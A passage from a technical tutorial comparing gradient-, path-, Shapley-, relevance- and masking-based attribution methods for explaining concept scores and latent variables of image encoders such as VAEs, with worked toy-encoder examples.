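The plain gradient takes little compute and depends only on the function the encoder computes. But its maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. This could be because the network does rely on scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested this by replacing the same corner of every training image with random values, so that it carried no information about the class. The trained classifier's saliency maps still had non-zero values there. So at least some of the noise is unrelated to anything useful for the task, although the network's output may still respond slightly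 to those pixels.

Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient both change the backward pass. Let a be the output of a relu unit and R the gradient that reaches it from the layers above. The rules for passing R further back are:

- Plain gradient: pass R if a > 0.
- Guided Backpropagation: pass R if a > 0 and R > 0.
- Rectified Gradient: pass R if a × R > τ, where τ is a threshold.

Guided Backpropagation produces sharp maps with one backward pass, but it drops every unit that lowers the score. In the toy encoder, h₂ has a weight of −0.5, so the method discards it and returns (1, −1, 0), as if x₃ had no effect. The sharpness is also suspect, because later work proved that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

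Rectified Gradient is stricter. Kim and colleagues set τ separately for each layer, at a chosen percentile of the values a × R, and used the 98th percentile in their comparisons. Between about the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed and resembled those from Guided Backpropagation, probably because most ReLU outputs are zero. Above the 95th, a map of a butterfly showed only the spots on its wing. Because raising the percentile makes a map tidier, a tidy map is weak evidence that the model uses only a few features.

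The final step of Rectified Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, traced the poor highlighting of dark eyeglasses to this multiplication. A black pixel has the value 0, so its importance is 0 whatever the gradient. When they left out the multiplication, the same VAE's maps highlighted dark glasses much better. Rescaling the pixel values only changes which colour is affected. Many ImageNet classifiers centre pixel values around 0, so middle grey pixels get little or no importance, and Brocki and Chung found that this made maps of great grey owls worse.

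SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) × the sum of ∂S/∂pᵢ at x + noise, over n random draws of the noise.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the derivatives over noisy copies of an image, which is less arbitrary than using the derivatives at one point. When Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small to see, one pixel's derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the network still classified the image correctly. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye, and the best noise level varied from image to image.

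*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the score. This no longer holds if absolute values are averaged instead, as in some implementations. Adding noise also creates inputs unlike the model's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples with pixel values outside the valid range.

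### Integrated Gradients

All these methods start from the gradient near the input, which can be zero even for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

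Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so x's attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

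The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the integrands for all features, each multiplied by that feature's change from x′ to x, add up to the rate at which S changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives S(x) − S(x′). In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point needs a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in scores, and using more points if they don't.

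For the toy encoder with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the gradient is constant along the path at (1, −1.5, −0.5), and the distances are 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying each gradient component by its distance gives the attributions (2, −1.5, 0). They add up to 0.5, which matches the change in score from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input.

If the baseline is instead (0, 0, 1), its score is −0.5. The gradient along the path is the same as before, but x₃ now goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The attributions are (2, −1.5, 0.5), which again add up to the difference in scores, 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

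Both results are complete, yet x₃ gets zero in one and 0.5 in the other. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero, however much the score depends on it. Sarpong and Commey give a starker example, f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ get equal credit. With the baseline (1, 0), x₂ gets all of it, even though the product would be zero without x₁. Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic, but not on the choice of baseline.

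### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition and an all-zero embedding (the vector that represents a token) for text. For the face VAE, a black baseline would bring back the sunglasses problem, because black pixels would again get zero attribution. The researchers also recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as a breakdown of the score itself. That makes sense for a class probability, where zero means the class is absent, but a concept score of zero doesn't mean the concept is absent. In a VAE, the prior pulls the latent representations towards the origin, so a score of zero probably belongs to something like an average face, and about half the faces in CelebA are smiling.

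An average image is another common baseline, but it may not resemble any real input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that in climate-like systems, the mean state may never occur and the path to it can pass through physically meaningless states. Similarly, a face blended with a grey average is unlike anything in the training data, and the encoder's gradients there may be erratic.

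Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, avoids relying on a single baseline. It draws many baselines x′ from the data, along with random positions α on the path, and computes the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

With enough samples, the attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines. The toy encoder's attributions are (2, −1.5, 0.25) when the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally likely.

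This method fits concept vectors well, because the faces without the concept can serve as baselines. Each map then explains why a face scores higher than the average non-smiling face. If v is the difference of means, the total attribution, averaged over the smiling faces that defined it, is

v · (mean z of smiling faces − mean z of non-smiling faces) = v · v,

the squared length of the concept vector. That gives a scale for judging a single face. The drawback is the number of samples. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to keep the benefit of random baselines at the cost of ordinary Integrated Gradients, by replacing the sampling with a weighted integral.

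### Shapley values and relevance propagation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For d input features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ S(T and i) − S(T) ].

The sum covers every set T of features other than i, and S(T) is the score when only the features in T are present. With these weights, φᵢ is the average change in the score from adding feature i, over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

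In the toy encoder with the baseline (0, 0, 0), adding x₁ raises the score by 2 if x₂ has not yet been added and by 1 if it has, so x₁ gets the average, 1.5. Adding x₂ lowers the score by 0.5 before x₁ is added and by 1.5 after, so x₂ gets −1. The attributions, (1.5, −1, 0), add up to 0.5, as they do with Integrated Gradients. The two methods divide this total differently, and neither is a mistake. Here x₂ gets a less negative attribution because h₁ is already 0 when x₂ is added first, and cannot fall further.

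Shapley values treat features symmetrically and don't need gradients, so they also work for an encoder that one can only query. Calculating them exactly for d features takes 2ᵈ scores, which is about a million for 20 features and infeasible for the 49,152 colour values in a CelebA image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, covers ways to approximate Shapley values. One of these, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the scores of randomly chosen subsets of features. For faces, one would also group the pixels into regions.

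The method also needs a definition of an "absent" feature. Replacing pixels with baseline values can produce an unrealistic image, such as a face with one eye blacked out. Filling them in with likely values, given the rest of the face, keeps the image realistic but requires another model. It can also assign credit to pixels that the encoder doesn't use, because they predict pixels that it does use.

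Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), by Bach and colleagues, starts with the score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Each unit thus passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received from below. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to the constants (biases) that layers add. A variant adds a small number ε to the denominator, because the fraction explodes when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

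LRP needs only one backward pass and handles flat regions better than the gradient, but the user has to pick a rule for every type of layer. Sarpong and Commey note that for ReLU networks without biases, the ε variant reduces to the gradient times the input, which again gives zero-valued pixels a score of zero.

Sources disagree on whether LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show two small networks for which it does, while Sarpong and Commey list the standard LRP rules as free of this problem. The two networks differ in where they subtract a constant, so the answer probably depends on how a given version of LRP handles biases. The face VAE's encoder has batch normalisation, which adds such constants, so anyone who applies LRP to it should state the exact rules they used.

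| Method | Attributions in the toy encoder | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1.5, −0.5) | 1 backward pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, −1, 0) | 1 backward pass |
| Rectified Gradient, τ = 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad, little noise | about (1, −1.5, −0.5) | about 50 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1.5, 0) | 20 to 300 backward passes |
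| Expected gradients, baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (2, −1.5, 0.25) | 1 backward pass per sample, many samples |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (1.5, −1, 0) | 2ᵈ scores, or a sampled approximation |
| LRP, basic rule | (2, −1.5, 0) | 1 backward pass |

### Other paths from baseline to input

Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete attributions, so much recent work looks for a better path than the straight line. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the features with small gradients, to avoid noisy regions. Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Other methods route the path through the latent space of a generative model so that the images along the way look realistic.

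Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show why the path matters. They added a bump to a function of two variables and moved it around a circle, always far from the input they were explaining. The Integrated Gradients attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input, an effect the paper calls a shadow.

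Their method, Reveal-IG, moves through probability distributions instead of single images. It starts with pure noise, in which every colour value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a normalised scale. The means then move to the photograph's values while the noise shrinks, typically to a standard deviation of 0.25. At each point on this path, Reveal-IG uses the average score G over random images from the current distribution. The attribution of pixel value i is

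∫ [ ∂G/∂μᵢ × dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ × dℓᵢ/dt ] dt,

where μᵢ is the mean, ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the variance, and t is the position on the path. The attributions add up to the change in G. Because of the variance term, a pixel that equals the starting mean can still receive credit. Broad noise at the start also averages out distant bumps, although the shadows do not vanish completely.

Murphy and Shrestha compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by restoring and removing pixels in order of attribution. When they ranked only the pixels that supported the class, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 0.104 for Guided Integrated Gradients and 0.076 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. When they ranked pixels by the size of their attribution, ignoring its sign, Blur Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher than Reveal-IG (0.199 compared with 0.196). Reveal-IG's main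 advantage therefore seems to be in distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. Results on tables of numerical data were more mixed, and KernelSHAP often did better.

These tests all used classifiers and regression models, so it is unclear how much of the advantage carries over to latent concepts. The formula can still be applied to them. The average concept score is v · (average z), so Reveal-IG would explain how the average latent representation moves along v as the photograph emerges from the noise. Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image on ResNet-50, roughly seven times as long as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. Its attributions explain the average score of slightly noisy versions of the photograph, which may differ from the photograph's own score.

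### Mean or sample, dot product or cosine

In a VAE, the score can use either the encoder's mean μ or a random sample, μ + σ × ε. With a sample, the score is

S = v · μ + Σₖ vₖσₖεₖ.

The second part is random, and so is its gradient, which shows how the pixels affect σ. Since each εₖ averages to zero, the gradient of the sampled score averages to the gradient of v · μ. Using the mean therefore gives this average in one pass, without approximating it from many samples. This argument does not hold for Guided Backpropagation or Rectified Gradient, because their thresholds don't average out this way. The mean is also better for computing v, because a latent variable that carries no information has the same mean for every image and so contributes exactly zero to a difference of means. Random samples would leave some noise in v.

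Brocki and Chung suggest that cosine similarity could replace the dot product. It divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only whether z points the same way as v. Its gradient with respect to z is proportional to

v − (v · z / ‖z‖²) z,

which is v without the part that lies along z. In the toy encoder this changes (1, −0.5) to (0.75, −0.75), and the gradient over the inputs becomes proportional to (1, −2, −1) instead of (1, −1.5, −0.5). The input x₃ now matters as much as x₁, when before it mattered half as much.

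The dot product fits the idea that one can keep moving further in a concept's direction, and a classifier with a flat boundary uses the same score. Cosine similarity makes more sense if the length of z reflects something irrelevant, such as the photograph's contrast. But cosine similarity is undefined at z = 0 and changes rapidly nearby, which could cause problems for Integrated Gradients if the baseline's latent representation is close to the origin. Brocki and Chung propose checking which score better separates inputs with and without the concept.

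### The sign of the map

The same input feature can correctly have a negative value in one map and a positive value in another. In the toy encoder, the gradient for x₃ is −0.5 because raising x₃ lowers the score. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 1) gives x₃ an attribution of +0.5 because lowering x₃ from 1 to 0 raised the score. A caption such as "red pixels support smiling" suits an Integrated Gradients map if it also names the baseline. A gradient map would need a caption such as "brightening the red pixels raises the smile score".

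Many gradient maps show only absolute values, which hides whether brightening or darkening a pixel raises the score. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, where the gradient for a ball is negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. They consider the sign informative for handwritten digits that are always white. Brocki and Chung suggest clipping negative gradients to find the pixels that increase the score most, but for a concept such as dark glasses, this would remove pixels that raise the score when darkened.

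Each pixel in a colour image has three attributions, one per channel, so we also have to choose how to combine them. Summing them preserves completeness, but a strong positive value for blue can cancel a strong negative one for red. Taking the largest absolute value avoids this cancellation but loses completeness. A few extreme pixels can also make the rest of a map look black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile before drawing it.

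### Models without an encoder

For a GAN, computing the score first requires inversion, which maps the input x to a latent vector. If a separately trained encoder E estimates this vector, the score is S = v · E(x) and all the methods above apply, but the resulting map describes E rather than the GAN.

The alternative is to search for the latent vector z* whose generated image G(z*) is closest to the photograph. Small changes in the photograph then shift z*, and one can calculate by how much. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the latent variables at z*. If the search minimises the squared difference between the pixels and the match is nearly perfect, the gradient of v · z* with respect to the photograph is

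J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ v.

The formula contains only the generator's derivatives, so the map explains the GAN. If all latent variables have equally strong and unrelated effects on the pixels, JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the map is proportional to Jv. Jv is how the image changes when the latent vector moves along v, so in this case attribution gives no independent check on what the generator does.

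In practice, G(z*) doesn't match the photograph exactly. If the GAN cannot draw a particular pair of glasses, G(z*) shows the face without them or with different ones, and the score is for that face instead. A latent error δ changes the score by v · δ, so a small error along the concept vector changes it more than a large one at right angles to the vector. Integrated Gradients adds more chances for error because every blend of baseline and photograph on the path needs its own inversion. The search may jump from one solution to another between neighbouring blends, and then the attributions no longer add up to the difference in scores.

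A similar issue arises when a path runs through a generative model's latent space. According to *FRInGe* (2026), one such method, as configured in its tests, starts and ends the path at a VAE's reconstructions, so the explanation omits anything the VAE fails to reconstruct.

With a diffusion model, the search is unnecessary if the concept vector is defined in the space of bottleneck activations at one denoising step. One adds the amount of noise for that step to the photograph, runs the network once, and differentiates the concept score with respect to the photograph. The result depends on the random noise, so averaging over several draws is sensible.

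For a GAN, one can measure the inversion error on images the GAN generated, because their true latent vectors are known. Comparing v · z* with v · z on a few hundred of these images shows how far off the scores are. The error will probably be larger for real photographs, since the GAN may not be able to produce them.

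## Explaining latents when no concept has been named

A concept score needs a concept vector, so someone must first label examples, write a prompt or name a direction. But someone with an encoder for heart scans may want to know what its representations depend on before having any concept in mind. Attribution still needs a single number to explain, which can be the value of one latent variable, a measure of the whole representation, or the input's similarity to some chosen examples.

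### One latent variable at a time

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, make a separate map for each latent variable. They adapt Grad-CAM, a method for classifiers that works on the encoder's last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. This layer has n channels, A₁ to Aₙ, each of which is a small grid of activations. For latent variable zᵢ, the steps are:

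1. Encode the image and draw a sample of its latent representation.
2. Compute the derivative of zᵢ with respect to every position in every channel.
3. Average the derivatives within each channel k to get a weight αₖ.
4. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative values to zero:

Mᵢ = relu(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ).

Liu and colleagues call the results attention maps, although these maps are unrelated to a transformer's attention layers. In their examples, each latent variable's map highlights a consistent region across images. If that were true in general, one could name a latent variable by looking at a few of its maps.

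The maps are coarse. A typical encoder for images of 64 by 64 pixels has four layers that each halve the width and height, so the last layer outputs a 4 by 4 grid in which each cell covers at least 16 by 16 pixels. Such a map can separate the top of a shape from the bottom, but not its edge from its interior.

Setting negative values to zero causes another problem, because the sign of a latent variable is arbitrary. If the encoder reverses the sign of zᵢ and the generator undoes the reversal, the VAE produces the same images and has the same training loss. But the map for zᵢ becomes relu(−(α₁A₁ + … + αₙAₙ)), which is bright only where the original map was dark.

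### Why the axes may be arbitrary

The standard Gaussian prior has the same shape after any rotation, so the directions of the latent axes can be as arbitrary as their signs. Let z be a latent vector drawn from the prior, and let u = Qz be the same vector after a rotation Q. If G is the original generator, then the generator G′(u) = G(Qᵀu), where Qᵀ undoes the rotation, turns u into the same image that G makes from z. The rotated model generates the same images with the same probabilities, so no amount of unlabelled data can determine which set of axes is right.

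Suppose that z₁ stands for smiling and z₂ for eyeglasses. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the latent variables

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, then u₁ and u₂ are too, so a penalty on dependence between latent variables would not rule them out. But the gradient map for u₁ is the sum of the smile map and the eyeglasses map, divided by √2. It highlights both the mouth and the eyes, with no indication that another pair of axes would separate smile from eyeglasses.

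In practice, training a VAE does favour some axes over others, because the usual encoder outputs a standard deviation for each latent variable but no correlations between them. Such an encoder generally can't represent a rotated bell curve exactly unless the curve's standard deviations are equal. This restriction doesn't specifically favour axes that match human concepts.

Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, cite a 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues for the conclusion that effective disentanglement requires some supervision. Their own model gets it from measurements of the heart. It reserves one latent variable for each chosen attribute, such as the volume of a region, and adds a penalty for every pair of patients i and j in a training batch:

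| tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ) |.

Here z is the patient's value of the reserved latent variable, a is the measured attribute, sgn gives the sign of the difference as +1 or −1, and δ is a setting. Suppose patient i has the larger volume and δ is 1. The penalty is |0.46 − 1| = 0.54 if zᵢ is 0.5 above zⱼ, and 1.46 if it is 0.5 below. Reducing the penalty therefore makes z rank patients by volume, although z need not be proportional to volume.

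Cetin and colleagues then compute maps like those of Liu and colleagues for the reserved variables, whose meaning they already know. This approach requires someone to choose the attributes before training and measure them for every scan. The penalty also doesn't stop other latent variables from carrying information about volume, which a map of the variable reserved for volume would miss. Correlated attributes, such as a region's volume and its maximum diameter, rank patients in nearly the same order, so their maps may look alike.

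### Do disentangled latent variables have separate maps?

Even without labels, training for disentanglement might find useful axes in practice. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether it makes the maps of different latent variables easier to tell apart. They trained 120 VAEs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 120 on dSprites (simple white shapes that vary in position, size and other factors). Half were β-VAEs, which multiply the KL penalty by a number β, and half were TC-VAEs, which penalise statistical dependence between latent variables. They trained 20 models of each type per dataset at each of β = 1, 5 and 10, where a higher β means stronger pressure to disentangle.

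For each model, they used Gradient SHAP, a version of expected gradients that also adds noise to the input, to map which pixels each latent variable depends on. They then measured how strongly these maps correlated with each other. If disentanglement gave each latent variable its own part of the image, this correlation would fall as a higher β increased the pressure to disentangle. On MNIST, the rank correlation between β and the similarity of the maps was −0.15, which is not clearly different from zero with 120 models. On dSprites it was +0.43, so the maps became more alike as β rose.

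Crabbé and van der Schaar explain this by pointing out that different factors can depend on the same pixels. Both the position and the size of a shape are visible at its edges. Take a white bar with its left edge at p and its right edge at q:

position = (p + q)/2, width = q − p.

The derivatives with respect to the two edges are ½ and ½ for position, and −1 and 1 for width. An encoder with one latent variable for each factor is perfectly disentangled, yet each variable depends equally strongly on both edges. Only the signs distinguish the two patterns, and a map of absolute values would not show them.

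Crabbé and van der Schaar also looked at individual maps. From each set of 120 models they picked the one whose maps were least alike, so these examples should favour disentanglement. One MNIST latent variable still responded to one image but not to a similar one. A dSprites latent variable depended on the interior of one square but only on the edges of another.

This conflicts with the consistent regions that Liu and colleagues report. Both observations rest on a few examples, and the two papers use different kinds of map. In a 4 by 4 grid, the interior and edges of a small square may well fall into the same few cells, so a coarse map could look consistent when a pixel-level map does not. The two papers agree better on whether different latent variables have different maps. Liu and colleagues show maps for two latent variables of a FactorVAE, another model that penalises dependence between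 latent variables, and the maps overlap.

They respond by penalising the overlap during training. For two maps A and B, the penalty is

2 × (sum over positions of the smaller of A and B) / (sum over positions of A + B),

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no bright positions. With this penalty, the best disentanglement score on dSprites rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, at a similar reconstruction error. The maps also became visibly separate, but that is what the penalty rewards, so it does not show that well-disentangled variables have separate maps of their own accord. For position and size, separate maps may even be misleading, since both factors are visible at the same edges.

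Another measurement by Crabbé and van der Schaar supports disentanglement more. For each pixel, they computed each latent variable's share of the absolute attribution, and then the entropy of these shares. Entropy is 0 if one latent variable has all the attribution and highest if the shares are equal. Entropy fell as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites, so fewer latent variables responded strongly to each pixel. Even so, it stayed fairly close to its maximum, which is about 1.1 for the MNIST models, with three latent variables, and 1.8 for the dSprites models, with six.

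Some of the fall in entropy may come from latent variables that have nearly switched off. Crabbé and van der Schaar point to a dSprites model in which one latent variable had much smaller attributions than the others. Its attribution map could have the same pattern as the other maps, and so correlate with them, but its small values would still lower the entropy. A higher β increases the KL penalty for using a latent variable, so it probably leaves more of them idle.

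### Attributing the whole representation

If the axes are arbitrary, it helps to have a target that doesn't depend on them. Liu and colleagues needed a single map for a whole representation to find anomalies in images. They trained a VAE only on normal images, encoded a test image, and made a map from the sum of all its latent means. When they trained it on the digit 1, the map of a 7 highlighted the horizontal bar. In video frames of a footpath, the maps located cars and bicycles, which counted as anomalies, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Subtracting the VAE's reconstruction from the frame scored 0.86.

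These maps locate unusual objects, but the sum of the latent variables still depends on the choice of axes. Suppose an object raises one latent variable by 3 and lowers another by 3, so the sum does not change. If we flip the sign of the second variable, which is arbitrary, the same object raises the sum by 6.

The label-free importance of Crabbé and van der Schaar uses a dot product instead. For an encoder f and an input x, the explanation target is

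g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃) = f₁(x) f₁(x̃) + f₂(x) f₂(x̃) + …

Here x̃ is the copy of the input that the attribution method varies, while f(x) stays fixed. The map is a sum of the maps for the individual latent variables, each weighted by that variable's value for x. A variable at 0 contributes nothing, which makes sense if it comes out of a relu and 0 means inactive. A variable at −2 has a weight of −2, so input features that push it further down get positive attributions. In a VAE, whose prior is centred on 0, the map emphasises latent variables whose values for x are far from typical.

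If the attribution method is linear, one run on g replaces the separate maps. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two functions are the sum of its attributions for each. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP are linear, but Guided Backpropagation is not, because it discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

If the method also has the completeness property, the attributions add up to

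‖f(x)‖² − b₀,

where b₀ is the value of g at the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The map therefore divides up the squared length of the representation among the input features.

The toy encoder from the previous section shows what this target can miss. Its latent variables are h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ + x₃), and both equal 1 at the input (2, 1, 0). The target is then

g = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ + x₃) = x₁ + x₃,

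with the gradient (1, 0, 1). Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives (2, 0, 0), which adds up to the squared length of 2. The input x₂ gets nothing in either case, although raising it by 0.1 changes the representation from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1). That change is at right angles to (1, 1), so it leaves the dot product as it was. For the concept vector (1, −0.5), the same x₂ had the largest gradient of all. A zero in a label-free map therefore does not mean that the encoder ignores an input feature.

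Rotating the latent space does not affect the target, because a rotation preserves dot products:

(Q f(x)) · (Q f(x̃)) = f(x) · f(x̃).

This removes the effect of arbitrary axes and signs, but other arbitrary choices can still change the map. Adding a constant vector c to all representations changes the weights from f(x) to f(x) + c, which changes the map too. A VAE's prior discourages such a shift, but a plain autoencoder has no prior, and its generator could undo the shift without losing accuracy. Stretching one of the axes has a similar effect.

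Because the maps are pictures over the input, they also allow a comparison between encoders whose latent variables have nothing to do with each other. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained MNIST autoencoders of the same design on three tasks: reconstructing the image, removing noise from it, and filling in missing pixels. They also trained a digit classifier with the same encoder layers. The average correlations between the label-free maps were moderate:

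| | Reconstruction | Denoising | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.39 | | |
| Filling in | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The classifier's maps differed from the autoencoders' maps no more than the autoencoders' maps differed from each other, so training with labels changed the important pixels about as much as switching from one unlabelled task to another. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the places where two people look in the same picture typically correlate about as strongly as these maps do. They do not report a more useful comparison, between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting points. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the difference between maps comes from the task and how much from chance in training.

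### Masking the input instead of differentiating

*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) also compares an input with altered versions of itself, but it uses cosine similarity and hides random parts of the image. Cosine similarity is at its maximum when an input is compared with itself, so all its derivatives are zero there and a plain gradient map would be blank. Masking avoids this problem by making large changes to the input, and Integrated Gradients avoids it because most of its path lies away from the input.

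RELAX makes its masks in the way that RISE, a method for classifiers, does:

1. Fill a small grid with random zeros and ones.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random position, which gives a mask M with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask and encode the result.
4. Compute the cosine similarity s between this representation and that of the full image.

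After N masks, the importance of pixel i is

Rᵢ = (1/N) × the sum of s × Mᵢ over all masks.

A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay the same when the pixel is visible. Suppose every mask either shows or hides a pixel completely, with equal probability, and the average similarity is 0.9 when the pixel is visible and 0.5 when it isn't. Its importance is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A pixel that makes no difference has an average similarity of 0.7 either way, so its importance is 0.35 rather than 0. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other and lack the completeness property.

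The number of masks determines how precise the map is. For similarities between 0 and 1, Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error for a pixel stays below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

They use 3,000 masks and write that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. But their formula gives an error of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and an error of 0.01 would take about 26,500. The bound is conservative, so the real errors may be smaller, but an error of 0.03 would still matter for a difference like the 0.10 in the example above.

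RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty, the variance of s × Mᵢ over the masks. The idea is that hiding informative parts lowers the similarity by varying amounts, so high variance suggests that the pixel's importance score may be unreliable. In a photograph of two birds, three encoders all gave the bird in the foreground high importance and low uncertainty, but their results differed for the bird in the background. A variant, U-RELAX, removes the uncertain parts of the importance map.

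Part of the variance arises because some masks show the pixel and others hide it, and the rest comes from what else each mask hides. More masks make the estimate of this variance more accurate but do not reduce the variance itself, though they do reduce the error in the importance score. A low variance does not mean that another encoder trained the same way would produce a similar map.

The method needs only representations, so it works even if the encoder has no gradients. Wickstrøm and colleagues apply it to histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed image descriptor from before deep learning. However, masked images may be unlike anything in the training data, a problem that also matters for the insertion and deletion tests discussed later.

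### Comparing an input with chosen examples

Lin and colleagues object that similarity to the input's own representation may mean little to a person. A map of what keeps a dog photograph similar to itself could reflect what distinguishes it from cats, from other dogs, or from meaningless noise. Their method, contrastive corpus attribution (COCOA), lets the user choose the comparison. It needs a set of examples called the corpus, such as dog photographs, and a contrasting set called the foil, such as cat photographs or random images. The explanation target is

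S(x) = (average cosine similarity of x to the corpus) − (average cosine similarity of x to the foil).

Both cosine similarities are between representations. Since each is a dot product of vectors scaled to length 1, one can rewrite the target as

S(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖ · [ mean of f/‖f‖ over the corpus − mean of f/‖f‖ over the foil ].

The vector in brackets is a difference of means, like the concept vector that Brocki and Chung use, except that COCOA scales every representation to length 1 before averaging so that a few very long ones don't dominate. With smiling faces as the corpus and other faces as the foil, COCOA is thus a normalised concept score.

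In the toy encoder, suppose the corpus has the mean direction (1, 0) and the foil has (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (0.4, −0.8). The input's representation (1, 1) has the direction (0.71, 0.71). S is therefore −0.28, so the input resembles the foil more than the corpus. The gradient over the inputs is about (0.42, −0.85, −0.42). Raising x₁ or lowering x₂ or x₃ would bring the input closer to the corpus.

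The choice of foil matters as much as the choice of corpus, since whatever the two sets share cancels out. For bone X-rays, the corpus could be abnormal images and the foil normal ones. The corpus can also come from a class that the input does not belong to. For example, one can look for the pixels that make a photograph of a dog similar to cats, which label-free importance cannot identify.

Lin and colleagues found that a corpus of a single image can work well and that results hardly changed beyond about 20 images. A mixed corpus weights each group by its size, so if 80 of 100 dog photographs show spaniels, the map mostly reflects spaniels. They used 1,500 random training images as the foil. Their bound requires 1,060 images to estimate the foil's average similarity to within 0.05 with a probability of 0.99, if no latent variable can be negative. Latent variables in a VAE can be negative,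 so the same guarantee requires about 4,240 images.

They used the method to study SimCLR, an encoder that learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. The corpus was the original photograph, and the input was a cropped, flipped or recoloured version of it. For a photograph of a springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the dog's face in every altered version that a linear classifier on the encoder still classified correctly. When they rotated the photograph by 90 degrees, the classifier labelled it a llama, and the map highlighted the body instead. These are single examples, but they suggest that the encoder relied mostly on the face to recognise the dog.

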